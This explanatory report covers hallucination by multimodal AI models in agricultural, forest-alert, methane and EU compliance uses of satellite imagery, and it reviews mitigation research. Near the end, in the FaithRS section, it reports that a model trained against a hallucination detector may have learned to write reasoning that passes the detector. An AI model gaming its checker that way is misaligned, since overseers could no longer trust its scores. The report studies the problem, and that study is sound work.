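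*Hallucination Behavior in Multimodal LLMs Across Agricultural Image Interpretation and Generation Tasks* (Ghose, Bashir and colleagues, May 2026) tested four open models, all small or fairly old, including versions of Gemma and Qwen. The images the models had to interpret were close-ups of tomato leaves and pictures of strawberry plants in a greenhouse, and none came from an aircraft or satellite.

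For the strawberries, the team used 50 images with fruit and 50 without. The models correctly judged whether fruit was present 55% to 77% of the time, when guessing would score about 50%. Qwen's main error was saying there was no fruit when it was clearly visible. Scores for counting ripe and unripe fruit ranged from 32% to 63%. Three of the four models did worse at counting fruit than at finding it, but Qwen had the lowest score for finding fruit (55%) and the highest for counting it (63%). This suggests that a model's score on one task can't be used to predict its score on the other.

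The models distinguished healthy from diseased tomato leaves with 63% to 76% accuracy. Showing them one example image of each kind raised this to between 68% and 87%. A national agency might get a similar benefit by showing a model labelled examples from the region it is mapping, but leaf spots and fields seen from orbit are too different for these results to predict the size of the improvement.

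The study's most striking figure, 91%, is the rate at which GPT-5 drew biologically impossible pictures on request, such as a disease-free strawberry covered in mildew, after the researchers said they needed them for research. Without that justification, the rate was 64%. The 91% figure could matter to someone who trains a crop detector on artificial images, but it is not an error rate for a farm count because it doesn't measure how well the model reads images.

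Results from close-up photographs may become more relevant to official statistics. USDA plans to assess whether farmers could voluntarily submit photographs to improve yield estimates. If a model analyzed those photographs, mistakes like those in the strawberry test could affect the estimates.

### From a wrong total to a wrong decision

Governments and traders use crop estimates to plan imports, storage and aid. Suppose the region in the maize example has one million hectares and a yield of five tonnes per hectare. The map would overstate the maize area by 35,000 hectares and the harvest by 175,000 tonnes. A government that relied on that estimate might delay imports and discover the shortage only after the harvest, when prices had risen.

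This risk is greater for early estimates because there is less to check them against. NASA Harvest, NASA's agriculture programme, says satellite methods have identified several crops with more than 80% accuracy by midsummer. Figures available months before the final surveys are valuable, especially in countries where surveys are rare. But with 80% overall accuracy, the total could be nearly right or far too high, so an early figure needs its own reference sample.

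An error in area can also make it look as if crops have failed. If grain buyers report the region's true harvest of 500,000 tonnes, dividing it by the mapped 135,000 hectares gives a yield of 3.7 tonnes per hectare instead of 5, an apparent loss of about a quarter. In the United States, insurers and farm programmes use county yields, so an error like this could trigger payments for a drought that never happened. The official county estimates are partly protected because they come mainly from farmers' reports.

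### Payment checks in the European Union

A farm payment agency could estimate a region's total grassland perfectly and still refuse to pay a farmer whose meadow its software misread.

EU Regulation 2021/2116 requires member states to run an area monitoring system for payments based on land area, which regularly observes farmland using Sentinel satellite images or data of at least equivalent value. Software typically checks each parcel through the season for signs of activities such as mowing or ploughing and compares them with what the farmer declared. These checks don't require a multimodal model. An agency might add one to explain findings or answer officials' questions, but the model could generate a reason that the satellite data doesn't support.

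Most farmers follow the rules, so false findings can outnumber true ones. If 2% of 100,000 parcels broke a rule, and the software flagged 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it would flag 1,800 parcels correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so only 27% of the flags would be right. Small fields are especially prone to misreading. A strip 20 metres wide is only two Sentinel-2 pixels across, and unless the pixel grid lines up with its edges, only one pixel across its width lies entirely inside it.

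A farmer can usually respond before the agency makes a final decision. EU rules let farmers amend or withdraw a claim after the agency tells them about a preliminary finding, until a deadline set by the member state. A farmer who thinks the finding is wrong can instead send evidence, often a photograph taken with a phone app that records the time and location. If doubt remains, officials can examine sharper images or visit the field. A farmer who still loses money can appeal under national law, normally to an administrative body and then to a court.

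A photograph is good evidence of which crop is growing in a field, but it may come too late to prove that the farmer mowed a meadow in June. The farmer would then need dated invoices, machinery records or another satellite image. Knowing which images the software used and what it failed to detect would also help, because a finding of "no mowing" is hard to rebut without those details.

Member states must assess the quality of their monitoring systems every year, which should reveal some of these errors. But an agency can't treat every uncontested finding as correct. Some farmers will amend an accurate claim because gathering evidence would cost more than the payment. If the agency counts those cases as successful detections, its software will look more accurate than it is, and a new model trained on them would learn the same mistakes.

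## Environmental monitoring: how misreadings become false change

Environmental monitoring compares images of the same place taken at different times, so misreading either one can make it look as if something changed on the ground.

The simplest method for detecting change aligns two images and flags every pixel whose brightness differs by more than a set amount. Another method labels each image separately and compares the labels, so a place marked "forest" in 2024 and "not forest" in 2025 counts as loss. Analysts can also give a multimodal model both images and ask what changed.

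### What can look like change

Two images of the same place often differ for reasons other than lasting change. A deciduous wood is bare in winter and green in summer. A cloud hides the ground beneath it and casts a shadow some distance away that can look like burned land or a new pond. If a satellite views a forest from the east on one date and from the west on the next, it records a different mix of sunlit crowns and shade. A second sensor may record slightly different wavelengths or have larger pixels.

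Poor alignment creates false strips of change along forest edges. In *Inter-comparison of optical and SAR-based forest disturbance warning systems in the Amazon*, Doblas Prieto, Lima and colleagues found that maps and reference images were frequently misaligned, mostly by no more than a pixel, and allowed a 15-metre tolerance when scoring the maps. Radar avoids the cloud problem, but Reiche, Mullissa and colleagues (2021) report in *Forest disturbance alerts for the Congo Basin using Sentinel-1* that the short-wavelength radar on the Sentinel-1 satellites is sensitive to surface moisture and that heavy rain can leave artefacts in its images.

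A long series of images makes it easier to separate seasons from real change. *Isolating Anthropogenic Wetland Loss by Concurrently Tracking Inundation and Land Cover Disturbance*, a study of the US Mid-Atlantic region, used a common measure of green vegetation called NDVI:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

The researchers removed cloud and shadow, fitted a seasonal curve to each pixel's values from 2000 to 2018, and flagged any observation that differed from the curve by more than three times the pixel's typical error. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of observations of an unchanged pixel would still be flagged. An unchanged pixel with 50 clear observations would have a 13% chance of being flagged at least once, so one unusual reading is weak evidence of change.

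### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a model labels 10,000 places as forest or not forest and is right 95% of the time at each date. Its errors at the two dates are independent, and 1% of the places really change. An unchanged place looks changed whenever the model misreads exactly one of the two images:

chance of false change = (0.95 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.095

About 940 of the 9,900 unchanged places therefore look changed, or 9.4% of all places. The comparison flags a place that really changed if the model reads both images correctly or misreads both, which has a probability of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. It catches about 90 of the 100 real changes:

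precision = 90.5 ÷ (90.5 + 940.5) ≈ 9%

A model that is right 19 times out of 20 on single images has produced ten false flags for every true one.

The false flags split evenly between apparent loss and apparent regrowth. If all the real change is loss, a ministry that counted only loss would report loss on 5.6% of places, more than five times the true figure. Loss minus regrowth would come to 0.9%, which is nearly right because the false flags cancel out. As with crops, a reference sample could correct the loss total but not the map.

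Accuracy of about 95% is realistic for a simple two-class map. *Spatiotemporal monitoring and assessment of green oak leaf-roller outbreaks in Zagros forests* checked yearly maps of healthy and defoliated forest against 100 points on the ground and found overall accuracies of 94% to 97%. At those rates, comparing two maps with independent errors would falsely show change in roughly 6% to 11% of unchanged places.

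In practice, errors at different dates are often related, as with the wetland in the earlier example that a model mistook for forest every year. When the errors at the two dates have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

chance of false change = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors on the two dates, the false flags fall from 940 to about 190. If the comparison still detects 90 real changes, precision rises to 32%. But a repeated error can also hide change. A model that mistakes dense scrub for forest might label a place "forest" before loggers clear it and again after scrub has grown back.

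Errors can cluster in space as well as time. Independent errors leave scattered specks, which software can remove by ignoring patches below a minimum size. Haze affects thousands of neighbouring pixels at once, so the false change it causes can pass this filter and look like one large clearing.

### What more images can fix

Most forest alert systems start from a map of existing forest and check it against each new image. In the table, the starting map is correct, 100 of 10,000 forest places lose their trees, and each later image has an independent 5% chance of being misread. The system reports a loss only if all the later images show one.

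| Later images that must agree | Real losses reported | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 95% |
| 2 | 90 | 25 | 78% | 90% |
| 3 | 86 | 1 | 99% | 86% |

A second image removes 95% of the false reports, but also five reports of real losses. It removes far fewer false reports if the cause of a misreading persists. Suppose a dry spell makes a forest look bare, and a place misread once has a 50% chance of being misread in the next image too. About 248 false reports would then remain after the second image, and precision would be only 27%.

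Extra images don't correct errors in the starting map. If 100 of the 10,000 places mapped as forest were already farmland, each new image would correctly show no forest there, and the system would confirm most of them as losses. Even with three later images, precision would fall from 99% to about 50%.

### How a forest alert is raised and confirmed

RADD, a radar alert system from Wageningen University in the Netherlands, applies this idea using probabilities. Like the other forest alert systems described here, it's a conventional detector, so the error rates below don't apply to multimodal models.

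For the Congo Basin, Reiche and colleagues used images from 2017 and 2018 to learn the normal range of radar returns for each 10-metre forest pixel. The software compares each new image with that range and calculates the probability that the pixel is no longer forest. A result above 0.75 triggers an alert, and later images raise or lower the probability. The system publishes the alert as unconfirmed above 0.85 and confirms it if the probability exceeds 0.975 within 90 days.

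A probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so in a simplified calculation each such image triples the odds. Starting from even odds, two images give 9 to 1, or 90%, which is enough for an unconfirmed alert. Four give 81 to 1, or 98.8%, which is enough to confirm it. With an image every 12 days, confirmation comes 36 days after the first detection. An image that favours intact forest by 3 to 1 would cancel one of the others.

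Reiche and colleagues tested the alerts at 1,100 random points, including 500 inside alerts and 300 close to them, where missed losses are most likely. They checked the points mainly against satellite images with 3-metre pixels. Wageningen University's *RADD Forest Disturbance Alert* reports 2% false positives and 5% false negatives for confirmed alerts of disturbances larger than 0.2 hectares. The 2% is a share of the alerts, so precision was 98%; recall was 95%.

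These figures fairly measure whether an alert points to a real event, but not how well the alerts measure area. The team did not count an alert as false if it fell on ambiguous pixels at the edge of a clearing or on a clearing that predated 2019. In the cloudiest places, where no clear optical image existed, they had to check the alerts against images from Sentinel-1 itself. The team also counted natural events, such as landslides and shifting rivers, as disturbances, so a correct alert doesn't prove that people cut down trees.

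Small clearings are harder to map accurately. Nearly 80% of the events that Reiche and colleagues mapped covered less than half a hectare. Doblas Prieto and colleagues compared several systems in the Amazon and found that RADD did best on patches under a quarter of a hectare, but its precision on those patches was only 70%.

The Amazon comparison also shows a trade-off between false detections and missed loss. The optical system GLAD-S2 issued no false detections in the test but found only 85% of the loss. The radar systems found about 90%, and RADD's alerts arrived 41 days before the optical ones in heavily clouded regions. Optical detection isn't always this precise. *deFOREST* (2025), which combines optical and radar data, reports that its optical-only version marked scattered false losses in intact forest. That version's precision dropped steadily as the number of optical images fell,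 while the combined version's remained stable.

Global Forest Watch, an online monitoring platform, now merges four alert systems. Berger, Carter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Looking for the Quickest Signal of Deforestation or Vegetation Disturbance Globally?* that an alert starts at low confidence, rises to high confidence as the system that issued it collects more images, and reaches the highest level when two or more systems detect a disturbance in the same pixel within 180 days. They say requiring this agreement effectively eliminates false positives at the highest level, because two systems with different data and methods rarely make the same error.

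That is reasonable for errors caused by cloud or moisture, which affect optical images and radar differently, but less convincing for errors in the starting map. RADD and GLAD-S2 used the same forest map in the Amazon comparison, so both could flag an old farm that the map wrongly showed as forest. Outside tropical forests, only one of the four systems is available, so users cannot check its alerts against the others.

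That system, DIST-ALERT, detects any kind of vegetation loss, including in grassland and crops. Its developers have suggested using it to check compliance with the EU's deforestation law, according to Mongabay's *new alert system can track changes in grasslands farms temperate forests* (2025). But a harvested field can trigger an alert. WRI's *Land Disturbance Alert Classification System* describes another dataset that separates possible land conversion from fire, water and cropland dynamics.

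### Forest maps as evidence under EU law

The EU Deforestation Regulation bars products from the EU market if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many goods made from them. According to Mondaq's *EU Legislator's Amendment To The EUDR*, a company that first places such a product on the market must collect the coordinates of every plot where the product was produced, assess the risk of deforestation or illegality, and submit a due diligence statement.

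A company can compare the coordinates with a map of 2020 forest cover and with data on later forest loss. The European Commission publishes a 2020 forest map for this purpose, but companies don't have to use it and it has no legal force. No overhead image can show that the legality requirement is met. For that, the Commission's guidance lists evidence such as permits, contracts and court decisions, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)*.

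Maps differ partly because they use different definitions of forest. The regulation defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees over five metres tall and canopy cover above 10%, but excludes land used mainly for agriculture, such as cocoa and rubber plantations. The tree-cover filter on Global Forest Watch requires canopy cover above 30% and includes plantations.

The difference can mislead a company in both directions, even if each map is correct by its own definition. A tree-cover map may show a loss when a farmer cuts down old rubber trees to plant new ones, although the law doesn't treat this as deforestation. A search limited to tree cover would also miss the clearing of an open woodland with 20% canopy cover, which the law does treat as deforestation.

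Tree crops also cause misreadings because their canopies look like forest from above. If a map shows a shaded cocoa farm as forest in 2020 and a better map shows it as cocoa in 2026, the farmer appears to have cleared forest after the cut-off. If the first map instead labels young forest as cocoa, it can hide a later clearing. A company free to choose between maps could pick the one that shows no deforestation by its suppliers.

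A map can have high overall accuracy and still make many errors about change. *Is Cambodia the World's Largest Cashew Producer?* (2024) used a forest-loss map to estimate when land now under cashew trees first lost its forest. In an earlier test on 2,964 pixels, the mapping method was 93% accurate overall, but its precision for loss was 84% and its recall 75%. About one in six of the pixels it marked as loss were therefore wrong, and it missed a quarter of the real loss. Overall accuracy was higher because most of the land did not change.

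By early December 2026, the regulation did not yet apply, having been postponed twice by a year. Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), an Irish law firm's briefing of 2 December, gives the start date as 30 December 2026, or 30 June 2027 for micro and small businesses established before the end of 2024. However, small firms dealing in products already covered by the EU's older timber law must comply from the earlier date, and newly added products such as soluble coffee have until 30 December 2027, according to tv3.lt's *Pirkėjams*.

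Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Commission has opened proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to designate or notify the authorities that will enforce the law, as Miljö & Utveckling's *11 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda* reported in November.

### Who pays for a wrong map

The importer signs the due diligence statement and faces the penalties, which in Ireland's draft law reach €10 million or 4% of EU turnover, but producers do much of the work. The Standard's *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year* reports that many Kenyan coffee farmers are struggling to meet the requirements, which include coordinates for their plots. The regulation accepts a single point for plots of up to four hectares, so a small error in a phone's location could put a coffee farm's recorded point in a neighbouring forest.

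A cautious importer may drop a flagged supplier instead of investigating. The farmer may then lose the only buyer who pays European prices, whereas the importer has many other suppliers. Soy producers face a further cost because grain from different farms often goes into the same silo. They will have to identify the origin of lots bound for Europe, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Paraná pode ter 55% das exportações à União Europeia afetadas*. The newspaper also points out that land cleared legally in Brazil after 2020 remains excluded. Farmers who cleared such land have no map error to contest.

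Satellite findings have more direct financial consequences in Brazil. BNDES, the national development bank, received 5,592 active alerts of suspected illegal deforestation between February 2023 and April 2026, about 1% of the farm credit applications it handled. TNOnline's *BNDES veta R$ 1,1 bi em crédito para donos de terras* reports that the bank refused more than R$1.1 billion in loans. If the alerts had RADD's 98% precision, about 110 of them would be false.

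The bank's alerts come from MapBiomas, a land-mapping network whose platform allows validation with high-resolution images, according to R7's *BNDES barra R$ 728 milhões de crédito rural a proprietários que desmatam*. Validation should remove many false detections, but it can't show whether the owner had a permit. MapBiomas says its alerts identify lost vegetation but don't establish whether the loss was legal, as Agência Brasil's *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (2026) reports.

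A national rule would require all banks to check satellite data for deforestation after July 2019 before granting subsidised farm credit. It took effect for larger properties in April 2026, but in May regulators postponed it until January 2027 for the largest properties and 2028 for the smallest. They also accepted more kinds of document as proof of legal clearing and let farmers who had been refused credit reapply, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *CMN adia bloqueio ambiental no crédito rural para 2027*.

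Delaying the rule also has drawbacks. Wisentainer (2026), in *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT*, identified farms in Mato Grosso that received subsidised loans the rule might have blocked. Letting applicants submit documents and reapply can limit the harm from false alerts while keeping the check.

### Methane plumes

Methane is invisible but absorbs certain wavelengths of shortwave infrared light. Sentinel-2 records two bands in this range, and methane absorbs one much more strongly than the other. Software can compare the two bands, then compare the result with an earlier image of the same site taken when there was no leak. A plume appears as a streak that starts at a well, pipeline or landfill and spreads downwind.

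Detecting methane plumes is another form of change detection, with similar errors. Some minerals and roofing materials absorb the same wavelengths as methane, so a newly built roof can produce a false plume. Smoke and cloud edges can also resemble a plume in shape. Real plumes are easy to miss over water or uneven ground, and many leaks are too small for Sentinel-2 to detect. A missed leak can matter a great deal, since a site losing three tonnes of methane an hour releases about 500 tonnes in a week.

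The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System notifies governments and companies of large leaks. One of its tools is MARS-S2L, a machine-learning detector rather than a multimodal model. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (2025) reports that the detector found 78% of plumes, with an 8% false positive rate, at 697 sites not in its training data.

The share of its detections that are real depends on how often sites leak. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images contain a plume, and the 8% applies to the images without one. The detector would find 390 plumes, miss 110 and raise 760 false alarms, for a precision of 34%. If the programme sent a notice for every detection, about two in three would be wrong.

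Analysts therefore check detections before the programme notifies anyone. They can look at whether a streak follows the wind, starts at equipment that could plausibly leak and appears in other images. Unlike a forest clearing, a leak may stop within hours, so a clean image two days later doesn't prove that the first detection was false. Analysts also have to link the plume to the right operator, which can be difficult where several companies have wells close together.

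The paper reports 1,015 notifications in 20 countries and six persistent leaks that operators permanently stopped. The UN programme's *An Eye on Methane* (2025) puts the response rate at only 12%, up from 1% a year earlier. A run of false notifications would give operators another reason not to respond.

Miljö & Utveckling reported a provisional deal to give EU importers of oil, gas and coal until January 2029, rather than January 2027, before they must show that methane emissions are monitored and verified. Parliament and the Council still had to approve it.

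### How multimodal models do on change

The forest and methane results above come from systems that each do one narrow task. There is much less evidence on how well multimodal models identify change, and the available tests mostly cover built-up land.

Gollapalli, Reich and colleagues, in *Vision–Language Models in GeoAI Systems*, tested a model on brownfields, which are abandoned or underused industrial and commercial sites. They gave it pairs of satellite images from different years and asked whether anyone had redeveloped the site. Their final prompt described visual clues such as straight outlines and construction areas and required a yes-or-no answer.

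The model wrongly flagged as few as 0.9% of unchanged sites in a visually stable group and as many as 36.4% in a group the team had chosen for its ambiguity. In one of the stable groups, the model was 90% accurate, compared with 98% for the simpler clustering method it was meant to check. In the ambiguous group, the model was 72% accurate, compared with 56% for clustering. The samples for the two methods differed, so these gaps are approximate.

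On 200 new image pairs, the model flagged 15 sites, of which eight had really changed. It missed 17 of the 25 real changes. The provider's content filter blocked the requests for four other pairs. Precision was 53% in this sample, where one in eight sites had changed. If only 1% had changed, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%, though this figure is rough because the sample is small.

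Comparing images from three dates is harder than comparing two. *Decoding the Delta* (2026) tested general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on questions about sequences of three images. None exceeded 42% accuracy, while a model trained specifically to compare dates reached 70%. Specialised training clearly helped, but that model still got three in ten questions wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer general models may do better.

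*Forest-Chat* (2026) adapts a vision-language agent, a system in which a language model can call other tools, to answer questions about forest change. This could be safer than using a language model alone, because a user can inspect the change map behind an answer. But the language model can still make a false claim when the map is correct. If the map shows that three hectares of trees have gone and the answer attributes this to illegal logging, the image supports the loss but doesn't show that logging caused it or that anyone broke the law.

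### Detail invented before the model reads the image

Software can also add false detail to an image before any detector or multimodal model receives it. Cloud removal replaces hidden pixels with estimates based on images from other dates, radar or patterns learned in training. Super-resolution makes a coarse image look sharper. Going from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels replaces each pixel with sixteen, so the software has to infer most of the fine detail.

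If the detail inferred during image processing includes a house that doesn't exist, a multimodal model that reports the house is describing its input accurately. Checking the report against the processed image would make it look correct, so someone would have to check the original image to find the error.

The Allen Institute for AI acknowledged this problem when it released sharpened satellite maps in 2023. Ani Kembhavi of the institute told The Verge that its model might turn a rectangular building into a trapezoid. The model could also insert nonexistent vehicles or vessels based on patterns in its training images.

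Cesar Aybar and colleagues measured such errors in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution* (2024). They compared each sharpened image with both the coarse original and a real high-resolution image of the same place. They counted added detail as an improvement if it matched the real high-resolution image, and as a hallucination if it matched neither that image nor the original. Real detail that the software failed to add counted as an omission. Models that added more detail generally hallucinated more and omitted less.

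Better software can reduce both errors, but only up to a point. Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018) that, beyond that point, making restored images look more realistic must increase their average error. An analyst can see that a blurred patch is missing detail, but has no such cue when the software invents a crisp roof.

Cloud removal can hide change as well as invent it. If software fills a cloudy patch from last month's image, a new clearing under the cloud won't appear until the next cloud-free image. Standard accuracy scores barely change when this happens. Patrick Ebel and colleagues report an average error of about 0.03 in reflectance, on a scale from 0 to 1, for their cloud-removal method in *UnCRtainTS* (2023). A one-hectare clearing fills 100 of the 65,536 pixels in a typical test image. If the software shows forest there and is wrong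 by 0.15 in each of those pixels, the average error rises by only 0.0002.

Ebel and colleagues' method also estimates how uncertain each filled pixel is. A change detector could use that estimate to avoid treating a guess as an observation, but only if the estimate stays with the image. An ordinary colour picture exported for a multimodal model does not include it, so the model receives measured and filled pixels in the same form.

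## Techniques that reduce or expose hallucinations

Some hallucinations occur because a model attends to the wrong part of an image or can't make out the relevant part. A closer view can prevent these if the software can identify the area to enlarge.

### Zooming in where the question points

Liu and colleagues designed RADAR (Relative Attention-Driven Actively Reasoning) to find the relevant part of an image using a model's own attention, without retraining the model. The method is unrelated to radar sensors.

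Take the earlier question about the colour of a boat at a jetty. RADAR first splits it into a simple "where" question, which helps the model locate the boat, and a "what" question about its colour. The software records how much attention each patch of the image receives when the model reads the "where" question, and again when the model reads a request for a general description. It then divides one by the other:

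relative attention = attention for the question ÷ (attention for a general description + a tiny constant)

The constant keeps the division stable when the second figure is close to zero. The ratio filters out places that attract attention regardless of the question. If a bright container yard receives 20% of the attention both times, its ratio is 1. If the jetty receives 6% for the question and 1% for the general description, its ratio is about 6, even though the yard receives more attention. The software calculates these ratios for each layer and combines the layers with the highest totals into one map.

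It then tests whether the map is concentrated enough to justify zooming in:

focus = 1 − (entropy of the map ÷ logarithm of the number of patches)

Entropy measures how widely the attention is spread. On a map of 400 patches, the focus is 0 if the attention is even across all of them, 0.5 if it is even across 20, and 1 if it all falls on one. If the focus is above a set threshold, the software crops the image to a box around the patches that hold most of the attention. It repeats the process inside that box with the "what" question, which can produce a tighter crop. The model then answers from the close-up and the full image together, so it can still interpret words such as "lower left".

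On RSHBench, RADAR reduced GeoZero's hallucination rate from 49.9% to 38.8%, or from 185 to 144 of 371 outputs. False claims about attributes fell most, from 34% to 26% of outputs.

The measured drop in hallucinations depends partly on which AI model is the judge. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, which agreed most with people, the hallucination rate fell from 52.6% to 40.7%, and the drop was similar with Qwen3-Max. With Gemini 3 Pro, which agreed least with people, the rate fell by only 2.4 points, even when the judge had close-ups of the relevant areas. The improvement is probably real, since it appeared with the most reliable judge, but the published hallucination rates cover only RADAR on GeoZero.

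For other models, the team measured accuracy. On MME-RealWorld, Qwen3-VL-4B's score rose from 40% to 54% on colour questions but by only one point on position questions. GeoZero's counting score rose from 16% to 20%, which is still no better than guessing among five options. A simpler cropping method slightly lowered both models' scores on LHRS-Bench, so a close-up helps only if it shows the relevant part of the image.

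RADAR needs access to a model's internal attention, which commercial services generally don't provide. It also takes longer than generating a single answer, and cropping can't help if a boat is only two pixels long in the original image. If the first focus test fails, the model answers from the full image. A failed test would be a good reason to refuse to answer, but RADAR doesn't include a refusal step.

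### Three remedies in RSHallu

Zhou and colleagues tried to change how models answer. Their first remedy uses the earlier finding that a model can favour the right word in one layer and the wrong one at the end. The software looks at layers 29 to 31 and picks up to two that give the image more weight, relative to the question, than the final layer does. It drops a layer if the final layer considers both of its top words very unlikely, because intermediate layers can produce nonsense. It then mixes the scores for each possible next word:

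corrected score = (1 − r) × final-layer score + r × earlier-layer score

Suppose the final layer scores "Yes" at 5 and "No" at 4, while the earlier layers score them at 3 and 5. With r = 0.7, the value the team used for VHM, "Yes" gets 3.6 and "No" gets 4.7, so the answer changes to "No".

The second remedy is a pair of prompts. One is the earlier warning about false premises, and the other has the model write a one-sentence overview first and adds it to the question. The third remedy is fine-tuning on 30,000 questions and answers. Half of the questions are ordinary, and half contain false premises that the answers correct.

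The table shows the share of answers without hallucinations on RSHalluEval. An AI checker, not the experts, scored the answers, and it had access to the reference answers.

| Remedy | Model | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting final scores | LLaVA-1.5 | 49.7% | 50.4% | 0.7 |
| Correcting final scores | GeoChat | 40.5% | 43.1% | 2.6 |
| Correcting final scores | VHM | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.6 |
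| Warning only | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 |
| Warning only | Qwen2-VL | 70.4% | 74.6% | 4.2 |
| Warning only | VHM | 60.6% | 65.7% | 5.1 |
| Warning and overview | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.1% | 60.9% | 10.8 |
| Warning and overview | Qwen2-VL | 70.4% | 74.6% | 4.2 |
| Warning and overview | VHM | 60.6% | 65.2% | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen2-VL | 70.4% | 77.3% | 6.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as up to 21.63 percentage points, which is a mistake. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 50.07% to 60.90%, a gain of 10.83 points, or 21.63% in relative terms.

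The score correction helped least, and it worsened LLaVA-1.5's rate on image attributes, such as sensor type, from 31% to 20%. Used alone, the overview also worsened the model's overall rate, lowering it to 47.8%, perhaps because a mistake in the overview became part of the input for the answer.

Fine-tuning raised Qwen2-VL's rate on image attributes from 62% to 90%, but its rate on object attributes, such as colour and shape, only from 59% to 63%. A model can apparently learn from examples to recognise a panchromatic image much more easily than to make out a small car's colour. The exact mix of ordinary and misleading questions hardly mattered, as the four mixes tested gave overall rates between 76.0% and 77.3%.

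The warning is easy for any operator to try, but it may just make the model answer "no" more often. This would raise the model's score on a benchmark with many false premises, but would also make it miss more real objects in use. An operator should therefore also test the warning on questions about objects that are present.

### Training with a hallucination detector

In a later paper, Liu and colleagues trained models to revise their own reasoning. Their system, FaithRS, starts with a separate detector, a small model that takes an image, a question and another model's response. The detector identifies whether the response contains a hallucination, its type and the evidence against it. The team trained the detector on about 43,000 responses labelled by three AI judges.

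During training, the main model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the detector examines them. A "safe gate" then chooses one of three actions:

| Hallucination detected? | Answer correct? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Keep the response |
| Yes | No | Revise the reasoning and the answer |
| Yes | Yes | Revise the reasoning and keep the answer |

The last row matters because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a full rewrite might make that answer wrong. In the training reward, 40% of the weight goes to a correct final answer. Another 40% is based on the detector's findings and is split between the quality of the final reasoning and its improvement over the first draft. The remaining 20% rewards the correct format and penalises revisions that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

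Both the detector and the gate use the reference answer, which nobody has for a new satellite image, so neither can run in the field as described. Only the retrained model can be used there, and although it may have learned to reason more carefully, there is no gate to check it. A field version would need a detector that works without the reference answer and a gate that estimates whether the first answer was right.

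FaithRS raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 47.3% to 58.9% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, from 64.6% to 70.5% for the middle one and from 68.9% to 72.2% for the largest. Much of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, which preceded the detector-guided stage. Without that stage, the smallest model still reached 56.4% and the middle one 67.7%, so it added only about 2.5 to 3 points. However, the largest model's score on MME-RealWorld fell from 62.1% to 57.5%.

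These figures measure accuracy, not hallucination. During training, the smallest model's hallucination rate after revision fell from more than 85% to below 10%, but the detector that measured this rate also supplied part of the reward, so the model may partly have learned to write reasoning that passes the detector. In one of the team's test examples, the largest model correctly located a white building, then called the dark ground around it a storage area for coal or ore, though the image couldn't establish this.

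### Map records for what pixels cannot show

When nothing visible indicates a building's function, a map might reveal it, but zooming in and better training can't. *GeoArbiter* (Li, 2026) looks up an image's coordinates in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, and gives the model some of the records for the surrounding area.

GeoArbiter uses map records only for things that pixels can't show and relies on the image for everything else. It gives the model records about function or identity, such as schools, shops, offices and military sites, and withholds records about physical features, such as buildings, roads, runways and natural features. Only 11% of the records get through. In one example, a model guessed that a site was a stadium, and a record for a police post corrected the error.

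Li tested three models on 28,087 images with a four-option question about what the main site was for. In a second test, the researchers planted a false record of something that wasn't in the image, such as a helipad, and then asked the models a yes-or-no question about it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Site use, no records | Site use, all records | Site use, filtered | False record, no records | False record, all records | False record, filtered |
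|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 62.8 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 88.8 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| InternVL3 | 59.0 | 76.2 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 62.3 | 90.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.5 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 36.8 | 91.3 |

(The "no records" column for the second test gives the models' accuracy without the planted record.)

The filter kept about 85% of the benefit of the full map and prevented the harm from the planted records. The study also tried six prompts, including one that told models to trust the image for visible things and the map for functions, but these worked much less well. With a false record, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy was no higher than 44% for any prompt in the published table. Some prompts also made models say "no" more often when the object was present, which is also a risk with the warning in RSHallu.

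The second test overstates GeoArbiter's performance, though, because most of the planted records were of a kind that the filter removes. Although car parks are visible from above, OpenStreetMap groups them with schools and police stations, so false records of them pass the filter. These records misled the models in 83% to 92% of cases.

A false record about a site's function is more dangerous, because the rule passes it to the model without any information that might cast doubt on it. GeoArbiter treats function as invisible in images and passes on records tagged "military". If someone had tagged the school in Minab that way years earlier, the model might have repeated the label, even though images of the school contained clues to its use. A safer version would pass on the record with its date and separately check whether anything in the image conflicts with it.

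Giving models the filtered map records also reduced false claims in their descriptions, by 19% to 45% when the AI judge could see the records and by 10% to 26% when it couldn't. The lower range is more credible because the judge that saw the records was partly checking whether the models had repeated them.

When a name or function comes from a map rather than the image, the answer should cite the map record as its source. Otherwise, a reader may assume that a label such as "police station" was identified from the image.

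### Automatic checkers

A separate AI checker could flag false answers. The smaller checker that Zhou and colleagues trained works without reference answers, so an operator could run it on new images. It correctly classified 87% of the answers in its own validation set, which seems good enough for routine use.

The checker did much worse on real models. It rated 71% of LLaVA-1.5's answers hallucination-free, while the experts rated 53% that way. A checker that was right 87% of the time on both good and bad answers would have approved about 52%, so this one must have been less accurate or made most of its errors by approving bad answers.

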